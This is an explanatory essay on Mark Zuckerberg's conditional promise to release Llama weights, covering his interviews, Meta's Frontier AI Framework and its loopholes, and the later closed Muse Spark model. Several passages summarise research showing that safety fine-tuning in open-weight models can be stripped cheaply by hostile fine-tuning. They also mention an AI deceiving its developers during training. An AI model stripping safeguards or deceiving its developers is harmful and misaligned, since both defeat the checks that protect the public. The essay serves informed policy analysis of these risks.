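# Mark Zuckerberg's promise to release Llama's weights unless they become dangerous

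## What Zuckerberg said in the 2024 and 2025 interviews

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has offered the models for download since 2023. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta was more inclined than most large technology companies to publish its most advanced models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for that policy in public, but in April 2024 he said Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made publication irresponsible. Meta turned this limit into written rules in February 2025. It rewrote them in April 2026, while keeping its new model Muse Spark closed, and returned to open release between August and October 2026.

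### Weights, open weights and fine-tuning

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private and people use the model through the developer's products or servers, where the developer can filter requests and block customers who abuse the service.

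Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative objected in July 2023 that Meta restricts how people may use Llama 2, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*. LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a note on a Linux news site, called the label debatable at best. The licence matters less to the question of danger than whether people can download the weights, since licence terms will not stop someone who is planning a crime.

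The International AI Safety Report, quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), notes that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once it is available for download. A developer who finds a fault can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is one kind of mitigation (any measure that lowers the risk from a model). Other people can remove those refusals with more fine-tuning. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues cite suggests that this is easy because fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying abilities and rarely changes them.

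### The April 2024 interview

Zuckerberg stated the limit on his promise in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 18 April 2024. Marquette University archives the interview as Zuckerberg and Patel (2024), *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3, $10B Models, Caesar Augustus*. Meta released two Llama 3 models that day, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and was still training the 405-billion version. Zuckerberg and Patel discuss the dangers of open release about halfway through the transcript, which Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*.

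Zuckerberg said that nobody should be dogmatic about how they plan to develop AI and that Meta would consider each release as it came. He said he was strongly inclined towards open source but had not committed to releasing everything. Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that releasing it was not responsible. "Open-source until it's dangerous" is a paraphrase of this passage. Zuckerberg's own statement was looser, since he named no particular danger and left the judgement to Meta.

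Patel asked Zuckerberg what specific change, seen while training Llama 4 or Llama 5, would make him hesitate. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can show bad behaviour, which is acceptable as long as Meta can mitigate it. He was concerned less with what a model might do than with whether Meta could mitigate it afterwards. He compared this with social media, where Meta had identified 18 or 19 categories of harm and built AI systems to detect them. He expected a similar taxonomy for language models in time.

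That answer changed the test from capability, the "qualitative change" Zuckerberg had described a few minutes earlier, to mitigation. Under the new test, Meta could still release a model with a dangerous ability as long as the safeguards held. Facebook is a poor guide to whether they would, because Meta runs Facebook's detection systems on its own servers but runs none on copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

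Patel pointed out that if the mitigation is fine-tuning, anyone with the weights can remove it. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change, and asked how Meta would mitigate that. "That's true," Zuckerberg answered. He thought most people would use the model as released, but some acting in bad faith would try to strip out the protections. He called this an issue but offered no remedy before moving on to a different danger, the concentration of AI in few hands.

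Patel also suggested deception as a possible trigger for withholding the weights, such as Llama 4 lying to its developers during training. Zuckerberg replied that Meta mostly saw hallucination, meaning confident error, and that the deception he worried about most was people using AI to spread misinformation. He was clearer about who would decide. Meta would consider what it and outside researchers had observed and what it could mitigate, "and then we'll make our assessment". Releasing models openly was supposed to provide the outside researchers' view, but they could only study models that Meta had already published.

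### Whether safeguards survive in open weights

Research since the interview supports Patel's objection. *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces a July 2024 post in which Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said that his group could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents. Joshua Saxe of Meta replied that the company respected the concern and had published its security tests, a white paper and three guardrails. Guardrails are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so they help businesses that choose to run them but don't constrain users who leave them off.

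OpenAI carried out the most thorough test by a developer before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier developers, including Llama 3's, had estimated harm from how often a model refuses unsafe requests, which measures only the released version. OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as the attacker, assuming an adversary who had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

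After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe prompts, and its general abilities were intact. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and trailed it on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. In hacking, it scored below o3, and neither model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

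OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from this evidence that the larger model did not reach "High" even after such training. The case for release therefore depended on the model being too weak to do serious damage even without its refusals, and on the other open models that people could already download. The second reason is weaker. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated them. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level, and they thought even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

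Zuckerberg had also mentioned in the interview that a developer can try to mitigate risk by not training certain knowledge into a model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on models of 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. Their stricter filter removed the documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A version with a second stage of checking used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered ones on the target material and equally well on unrelated subjects. Others had found that safeguards added after training fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, often fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text.

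This is a large improvement, but the researchers acknowledge its limits. They tested factual knowledge with quiz questions, which is different from testing the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it, and none of the defences they tried withstood a combination of attacks. The results from gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI had cut several of its biology datasets roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found the model no weaker at biology than they would otherwise have expected, although halving some data is a much milder step than removing a topic.

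*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) has since challenged *Deep Ignorance* on a more basic point. It reports that the same apparent resistance can easily be produced in the unfiltered model, which was trained on the dangerous material, by changing its parameterisation, the mathematical form its weights take. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that filtering protected the model, and the paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. A filtered model still lacks the dangerous knowledge when its developer publishes it, and the disagreement is over how much work it takes to put that knowledge back.

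Other work from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem is solved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide for developers, states that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user can make, and calls for worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning before any open release. Results have also been hard to compare because studies used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit tried on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, was a response to this problem. Few developers run hostile fine-tuning tests before release, or at least few publish them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which such tests had been reported.

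This complicates Zuckerberg's test, which depends on what Meta can mitigate. If a developer cannot count on safeguards in open weights, Meta has to judge a model by what it can do once a determined person has altered it, and somebody has to say in advance how much capability is too much.

### Concentrated AI and the limits of the security analogy

Zuckerberg granted Patel's point about fine-tuning but argued that concentrating AI could be as dangerous as spreading it. He said it would be bad for one institution to have an AI far more powerful than everyone else's, and that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having such an AI than about an AI system doing something bad.

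He supported this with an analogy from computer security. Software is full of undiscovered holes. Someone who travelled back a year or two with today's knowledge of them could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might be able to do the same. Open-source software has helped society cope with such holes because many people inspect the code, and a repair made in one place spreads to banks, hospitals and governments. He thought widely available AI would harden the world's systems in the same way and keep the various powers in check.

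Patel asked how the existence of open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem with one. Zuckerberg said that an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger AI. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons were different. Zuckerberg said he did not know that everything worked the way he had described, and agreed that it made sense for worried people to focus on bioweapons. He said developers could leave some knowledge out of a model, but that a sufficiently bad actor with no other AI to balance them "could be a risk", and one to watch for.

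The analogy holds best in software security, the field he took it from. Defenders can use a published model to search their own code for holes before attackers do, and a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. Smaller organisations gain most from this, since they could not build such a model themselves.

Zuckerberg's argument depends on the defender having stronger AI than the attacker, but publishing the best available model gives both the same one. Mowshowitz made this objection in July 2024, arguing that Meta can protect its social networks because its tools are better than its attackers'. Zuckerberg's own example in the April interview is consistent with this. He described the contest with states that interfere in elections as an arms race, which Meta was winning because its systems improved faster than theirs.

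Incentives also differ. Someone who runs Linux, the open-source operating system, wants their own machine to be secure, and a failure mostly harms them. Someone running an AI model may want it to be unsafe or may not care, and Mowshowitz noted that the harm can fall on others. Biology is the hardest case because human bodies can't be updated like software. A vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials, manufactured and distributed while the disease spreads, and giving defenders a better model shortens only some of those stages.

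The remaining part of the argument is a sound warning against leaving advanced AI to one or two owners, but it does not follow that every model should be open. Mowshowitz objected that the choice is not between having open models and having none. A company could withhold one dangerous model and keep publishing weaker ones, which is roughly what Zuckerberg had said Meta would do.

### The business case

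Late in the interview, Patel asked whether Meta would publish a model that cost $10 billion to develop if evaluators who could fine-tune it had established that it was entirely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* reported the condition as a benefit to everyone involved, but in the transcript Zuckerberg says "us".

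Zuckerberg gave several reasons why releasing the weights might help Meta. The company had published its server designs through the Open Compute Project, the industry had standardised on them, and prices had fallen, saving Meta billions. If outside developers found a way to run its models 10 per cent more efficiently, that could save billions more. He also resented the power of Apple and Google to decide which features Meta could put on a phone, and did not want a few owners of closed models to have the same power over AI. Industry analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) suggested another motive: Meta has no cloud-computing business of its own, so it gains when other companies' clouds host Llama.

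Zuckerberg also said that if the model itself became the product, publishing it would be a "trickier economic calculation", though he did not think Meta was in that position. From April 2024, the policy therefore let Meta withhold a model for either safety or financial reasons. An outsider could tell which reason applied only from published evidence about that particular model.

Patel said he wanted a written framework, like those of other laboratories, that named the concrete findings that would rule out open release. Zuckerberg said this was fair for existential risk, but he preferred to focus on fraud, violence and similar harms, which he expected to remain the main ones for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Meta published its first written thresholds ten months later, in the Frontier AI Framework.

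### The July 2024 essay

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, including the 405-billion-parameter model, and Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". It is much less guarded than the interview. In a passage reproduced by LWN, he wrote that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard. That phrase, which Entrepreneur highlighted, is in tension with deciding case by case whether to release each model.

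Zuckerberg divided harms into unintentional and intentional ones. He relied on scrutiny to limit unintentional harm, because many people can examine an open model. He relied on larger institutions running AI at scale to counter individuals and small groups who intend harm. He argued that hostile states would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly deprive America's friends of them. Lennart Heim, in a reply that Mowshowitz quoted, answered that theft differs from publication because a thief keeps the model hidden, while publication gives it to everybody, including people with no state behind them. Heim added that weights are easier to guard than ideas because the files are so large.

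Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg was relatively reasonable in the April interview, willing to open some models and perhaps not others. In the July essay he saw a "True Believer" who now treated open source as the answer to everything, and he complained that the essay did not mention catastrophic risk even to deny it. He put the chance that the 405-billion-parameter model was safe enough above 99 per cent, but he based this on general knowledge of similar models and did not think Meta's tests had shown it. If Meta kept publishing stronger models, he expected that one would eventually be dangerous and that tests of this kind would probably miss it. He also offered a more charitable reading, in which the essay might be salesmanship and Zuckerberg would sound like an unwavering advocate until he decided to withhold something.

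### The April 2025 interview

Zuckerberg returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast a year later, in *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), which appeared on 29 April, soon after Meta released the first two Llama 4 models. He and Patel discussed open source at length, but he did not say that Meta would withhold weights if a model became dangerous. This silence is not a retraction, because Patel did not ask him about withholding weights and neither man mentioned the framework that Meta had published in February.

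Zuckerberg discussed the licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million users to reach an agreement with Meta before using Llama. He thought this was reasonable for a product that cost many billions, and said Meta would reconsider its strategy if the licence began to drive developers to other models. He mentioned whether open release could be safe and trustworthy only as a debate from the early days, and said Meta's teams had largely done the hard work on it. He was more concerned that other companies would stop publishing if Meta stopped, and pointed to Android, which started open and became more closed over time.

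In 2025, the security risks Zuckerberg raised came from other people's models. A model with ties to a foreign government might carry that country's values, or plant weaknesses in its code that the country's intelligence services could exploit later. This mattered to him because developers increasingly use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. He was fairly confident that, with filters and expert testing, they could distil models securely for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. He did not raise the worry about what a stranger might do with Meta's weights, which Patel had made him consider in 2024.

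Zuckerberg also took the possibility of rapid AI progress more seriously in 2025. In 2024 he had thought runaway improvement in AI was not particularly likely. A year later, Patel told him that many people in rival laboratories believed years of progress might take weeks or months once AI could do the work of software engineers and AI researchers. Zuckerberg called this "pretty compelling". He still expected shortages of computing power and energy to slow progress, but Meta was building agents to advance Llama research, and he guessed that AI would write most of the code for that work within 12 to 18 months. An AI that improves AI is an obvious candidate for the "qualitative change" he had spoken of in 2024, but he did not say whether Meta would release the weights of such a system.

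## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

In May 2024, a month after Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would consider each release individually, the company promised to set its limits in advance. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Meta among 16 signatories. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they chose them. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that they would publish their rules before the next summit, in France.

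Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, a week before that summit. In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the company argued for open release before describing the rules, and called open-sourcing AI "not optional" if America was to keep its lead in technology. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. It added in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that Meta had not acted entirely by choice, since it had already promised such a document in Seoul.

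### From catastrophic outcomes to a decision

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent and works back to the model. An outcome is in scope if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (nobody can bring it about today with existing tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Six outcomes met these criteria. Three concern computer security:

- an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help;
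- an AI system finds and exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can repair them;
- criminals use AI to run long, elaborate scams on a scale that does widespread economic damage.

The others concern weapons:

- people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact;
- highly skilled groups obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents;
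- highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios. In the software scenario, the AI finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average, and does so quickly or for much less than the black market charges. In one of the weapons scenarios, a small group without much skill consistently carries out complex laboratory procedures. Each scenario covers an essential part of causing the catastrophe. Meta reasons that if a model cannot get an attacker through that part, the attacker cannot cause the catastrophe.

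Meta then lists enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need for the scenario. For the network break-in, the example is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. For the weapons, the examples include PhD-level knowledge of the relevant field and the ability to write a complete laboratory protocol. Meta held back the full lists because it was still working out how to balance transparency against security.

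Meta first tests an early version of the model. If it is too weak in the enabling capabilities, Meta continues training and monitors them, using comparable models as a guide. If it is strong enough, Meta tests whether it would make the scenario possible. Experts may act as attackers, and Meta may run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group. Testers try to account for the tools and supporting software that an attacker might add. They may also consider the obstacles an attacker would still face, such as needing money, a laboratory or restricted materials.

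Staff then estimate the risk that remains after mitigations, and a leadership team approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further mitigations. Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate" but gives them no vote, and it does not name the leaders who decide. The written rules therefore added little to what Zuckerberg had told Patel about who judges a model.

The result of the assessment places the model at one of three risk thresholds.

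| Threshold | Test | Action | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
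| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release plan |

The boundary between moderate and high risk matters most for Zuckerberg's promise to publish weights, because Meta commits not to release a model rated high or above. Meta has no separate threshold for open weights, but it does consider how it plans to release a model. The same model could be acceptable on Meta's own servers, where the company can filter its use, but too risky to offer as a download.

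### What counts as "uniquely enabling" a threat

Meta's introduction defines the thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. According to the appendix, a model does this if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Center for AI Policy asked what would happen if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. Read literally, the appendix's definition doesn't cover Meta's model whenever an attacker could have used another one. The first company to release a model capable of helping with a weapon would therefore meet the threshold, even though a second company releasing an equally capable model would not. In April 2026 Meta changed "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute".

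The test for high risk has a similar problem, because the control group in an uplift study may use "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, called this a loophole when the framework came out, since Meta could deploy a dangerous model if an existing model, as deployed, was similarly dangerous.

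Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 20 per cent of the time without AI, 44 per cent with a rival's existing model and 45 per cent with Meta's. Meta's model raises the success rate by 25 points compared with using no AI, but by only one point compared with using the rival's model. Meta's definition allows the second comparison, and one point would not count as significant uplift. If Meta's next model raised the rate to 50 per cent, the control group could use the earlier Meta model, so the measured uplift would be five points, even though novices would succeed two and a half times as often as they did without AI.

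There is a good argument for using the smaller number. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that a model adds little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. If the rival's weights can be downloaded, Meta would prevent very little by withholding its own. But if the rival offers its model only through its own servers and blocks this task, the control group might do barely better than 20 per cent, and Meta's download would add almost the full 25 points. Stein-Perlman's qualification about how the existing model is deployed covers this case, but Meta's definition does not specify what kind of access the control group has.

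A baseline that includes earlier AI also rises with every release, so the total risk can become alarming even if no single release looks alarming. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that companies that compare new models with older ones, rather than with people working without AI, may gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal.

The "net new" criterion could have the same effect on the list of outcomes, because Meta says it may remove an outcome that no longer meets its criteria. If another company's model made one of the six catastrophes achievable at the scale and cost Meta describes, that catastrophe would no longer be net new. Meta would not have to remove it from the list, but it could, even though the danger had become real.

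Aidan O'Gara, another early commenter, thought the criterion might erase the difference between high and critical risk. An outcome is net new if nobody can achieve it at a given scale, with given attackers or for a given cost. Attackers can already make biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed, so any saving of time or money makes an attack possible on some budget that was previously too small. O'Gara concluded that a model that helps with an already achievable threat would always be critical risk, never high, and asked whether he had missed something. On his reading, Meta would have to stop developing models that it had meant only to withhold from release.

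I think the two levels can be kept apart in some cases.

A model might speed up one laboratory step for a small group that still could not finish the work. That would be uplift, but it would not make the scenario possible. The boundary is much less clear in the cyber scenarios, where an attack must cost "significantly less" than black-market services, because Meta does not say how much less.

### Thresholds without numbers

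Meta set no numerical limit for any of the three levels. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive measures of uplift, and that senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. It gave a similar reason for not fixing the scores at which enabling capabilities become worrying. This is a fair account of a young field, and Meta was not unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined 12 companies' rules and found that eight offered few or no quantitative risk thresholds. But the signatories in Seoul had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Outsiders had neither numbers nor the full scenarios, so only Meta could make that assessment.

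The bar for the cyber outcomes seemed very high to Stein-Perlman. The first requires an AI to carry out an entire attack on a fully patched network. A model that made a competent criminal far more productive but still needed human direction would not meet that requirement. Meta could still rate the model high risk for providing significant uplift, but that depends on a judgement for which it has published no measure.

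The Center for AI Policy raised a related concern about the early tests. They check whether *all* the enabling capabilities are present, so a model that helped greatly with one important step might not trigger the next round of testing. Meta reserves the option to study uplift in other cases but does not commit to doing so.

Meta can also lower the risk level assigned to a model after the model has failed an assessment. If a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development, applies what mitigations it can and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and repeats the assessment, which can move the model from critical to high.

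The reasoning behind this step is sound. Each of Meta's scenarios describes one part of a route to a catastrophe, and someone who can grow a pathogen but cannot spread it cannot yet cause an epidemic. But Meta would be deciding whether its own test had been too strict while it had a valuable model on hold. Moving the model to high risk would allow development to resume but would still bar release. Meta could release the model only if it also found that mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate.

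The framework's scope is uncertain too. In the introduction, Meta applies the rules to its forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, the same wording as in Seoul. In the appendix, frontier AI means only models that "exceed" those capabilities. A Meta model that only matched the most advanced models would therefore be covered under the introduction but exempt under the appendix. The narrower definition could exclude every model made by a company that is catching up with its rivals.

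Some dangers fall outside the framework whichever definition applies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists only cyber, chemical and biological threats for Meta. Several other companies also covered AI that automates AI research. Meta treats neither this nor deception, which Patel had suggested as a reason to withhold weights, as a catastrophic outcome in its own right. It mentions deception only as something that might make test results unreliable, and treats automated AI research as a way of enhancing a model's other abilities.

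### Mitigations that stop at the download

Meta lists four groups of example mitigations: fine-tuning; misuse filtering and response protocols; sanctions screening and geogating, which restricts access by location; and staged release, which gives outsiders time to prepare. Stein-Perlman did not find the list promising. Most of these measures work well only while Meta controls access.

Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the misuse filter and usually undo the fine-tuning. Sanctions screening and geogating can restrict who downloads the weights from Meta, but they cannot stop a recipient from sharing a copy. Staged release can help defenders, but its protection ends when the last stage makes the weights public.

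Meta's plans for testing mitigations have a similar gap. In the framework, Meta promises to test their robustness, including by trying to trick the model into breaking its rules, only for models that it is *not* considering for external release. Stelling and colleagues noticed this limit. Safeguards on open weights need at least as much testing, because attackers can try to defeat them in private for as long as they like.

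One answer is to set a lower threshold for open models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a margin of safety because virtually all safeguards are unreliable, and suggests staying well below the level of human experts, perhaps halfway to it. Meta says its tests account for how it will release a model, but it doesn't specify a margin of safety.

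### Meta's reasons, and what the critics credited

Meta chose to judge outcomes instead of drawing a line at particular capabilities. The same knowledge of biology can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a capability alone is a poor guide to harm. Capabilities also change quickly, while the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same. Meta argued that starting from outcomes would let it concentrate on the most urgent threats without holding back harmless models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, supports part of this argument, describing outcome-based thresholds as a way to connect a model with the harm that might ultimately follow.

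The approach makes Meta's aims easier to understand. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta more credit than any other company for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. The approach's weakness is that linking a test score to a catastrophe takes many judgements. Each obstacle an attacker still faces is a reason to rate the model's risk lower, and Meta decides how much each obstacle counts.

Meta also wanted to weigh benefits. It acknowledged that they are hard to measure, since nobody can easily put a value on the research a model makes possible, but argued that a company that ignored them might choose mitigations that destroyed the model's usefulness. Meta said it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical threshold. These include models at the high threshold, which Meta should not release according to its table of thresholds.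 The more natural reading is that the stricter instruction applies, but Meta did not explain how to reconcile the two.

Despite his objection, O'Gara called the framework a meaningfully stronger commitment to avoid deploying dangerous capabilities than he had expected from Meta, and he praised the people who had pushed for it. Stein-Perlman thought Meta was mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that it would protect such a model reasonably well if it offered the model through its servers. The framework was a real change for Meta, since Zuckerberg had written seven months earlier that its models would need to be open generation after generation.

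Stein-Perlman had less faith in the promise to stop development. Meta's critical rating depends on whether the company can mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment, so Meta could avoid the rating by proposing a narrower deployment, or by citing mitigations that would make the model safe even if they also made it much less useful. METR nevertheless counted Meta among the seven companies, out of 12, whose policies contained conditions for halting development.

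### What Meta published with Llama 4

The framework had its first public test on 5 April 2025, when Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout (109 billion in total) and Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion). The company described its safety work in a model card, a document that sets out how a developer trained and tested a model.

NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces the card. Under "Critical Risks", Meta says it used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but it gives neither results nor a conclusion. For cyberattacks, it describes a process much like the framework's, again without scores. Staff worked out which capabilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and concentrated on automated attacks, the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and harmful workflows.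 Elsewhere, Meta reports Llama 4's results on ordinary benchmarks to a tenth of a point and estimates the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons.

The version quoted in the *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has one more sentence on cyber risk than NVIDIA's copy. In that sentence, Meta concludes that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Neither version places Llama 4 at a risk threshold or gives a conclusion about chemical and biological weapons.

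Stanford CRFM gave Meta a point for disclosing its risk thresholds but none for disclosing its risk evaluations, because Meta had described how it assessed residual risk without publishing the results. Meta also scored zero on naming the outside organisations that had tested the models before release and on showing how much its mitigations had helped. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman also criticised Meta for not publishing the results.

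Stein-Perlman wanted to see the cyber tests because he doubted Meta's earlier ones. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he recalled that Meta's models had scored poorly on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests Meta developed, and that Meta had concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. When other researchers reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta acknowledged the limitation in the next version, CyberSecEval 3, but kept the same method. Stein-Perlman argued that Meta's tests could not have established that the model was safe, though he did not think it had been dangerous. Without details, nobody outside Meta could tell whether the Llama 4 tests were any better.

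None of this suggests that Llama 4 was too dangerous to publish. If Meta applied the framework, it must have rated both models moderate, and that rating may well have been correct. Meta also broke no explicit rule by withholding the scores, because the framework promises only to continue sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers. The Seoul commitments went further and asked each company to be publicly transparent about how it applied its thresholds, except where the details were dangerous or commercially sensitive.

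Meta argues in the framework that open release lets the wider community assess a model for itself. Outside researchers could test Llama 4 more freely than a closed model, but they did not know what result would have led Meta to withhold Llama 4's weights.

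## Muse Spark stays closed and the rules are rewritten, July 2025 to April 2026

On 30 July 2025, almost four months after releasing the first Llama 4 models, Meta published Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he warned again that the company might not publish everything. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He wanted the world to share the benefits of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, as broadly as possible. But he expected it to raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

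Zuckerberg did not say what the concerns were or which models might raise them. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, included the danger that AI would replace large parts of society. But in that part of the letter, Zuckerberg was criticizing companies that want to automate all valuable work, which has little to do with what a stranger might do with downloaded weights.

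In the letter, Zuckerberg also described a different way of sharing AI. In his July 2024 essay, he had wanted to spread its power by publishing models. A year later, he described a personal assistant that knows its user well, works through devices such as glasses and reaches billions of people through Meta's products. Meta can provide that without publishing any weights. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the letter a critical pivot and read the line about being careful as a safety statement that also mattered for Meta's business.

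### Size, competitors and safety

Zuckerberg gave a fuller answer on Meta's earnings call the same day (transcript in Meta, 2025). Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked him how his thinking on open source had changed. Zuckerberg said it had not particularly changed, because Meta had always published some models and kept others closed. He expected Meta to remain a leader in open models. But some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether publishing those was useful or "primarily helping competitors". He added that real superintelligence would raise different safety concerns, which Meta had to take very seriously.

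The remark about size would fit Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta previewed in April 2025 but did not release. Zuckerberg did not mention Behemoth in his answer, so the remark does not establish why Meta held it back.

His claim of continuity fits the April 2024 interview, in which he refused to promise that Meta would release everything, but it fits the July 2024 essay less well. He wrote then, as Nolan recalls, that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", since Meta did not depend on selling access to models. The concern about helping competitors was a change of emphasis and came as costs were rising. Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before. Its finance chief, Susan Li, did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue in 2025 or 2026.

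Zuckerberg also told analysts that self-improvement was a very important area of research, and that Meta teams had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that made a small number of improvements to Facebook's algorithm. He did not say how much self-improvement would make a model too dangerous to publish.

### A closed model from a new laboratory

Zuckerberg gave a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, the job of building Meta's next models. Fortune (2025) quoted his description of an "elite, talent-dense team" led by Alexandr Wang. Meta built the unit around Wang after investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, according to crypto.news.

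The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It ran the Meta AI assistant, and Meta planned to bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Nobody could download the weights. Selected partners could try the model in a private preview through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer could use.

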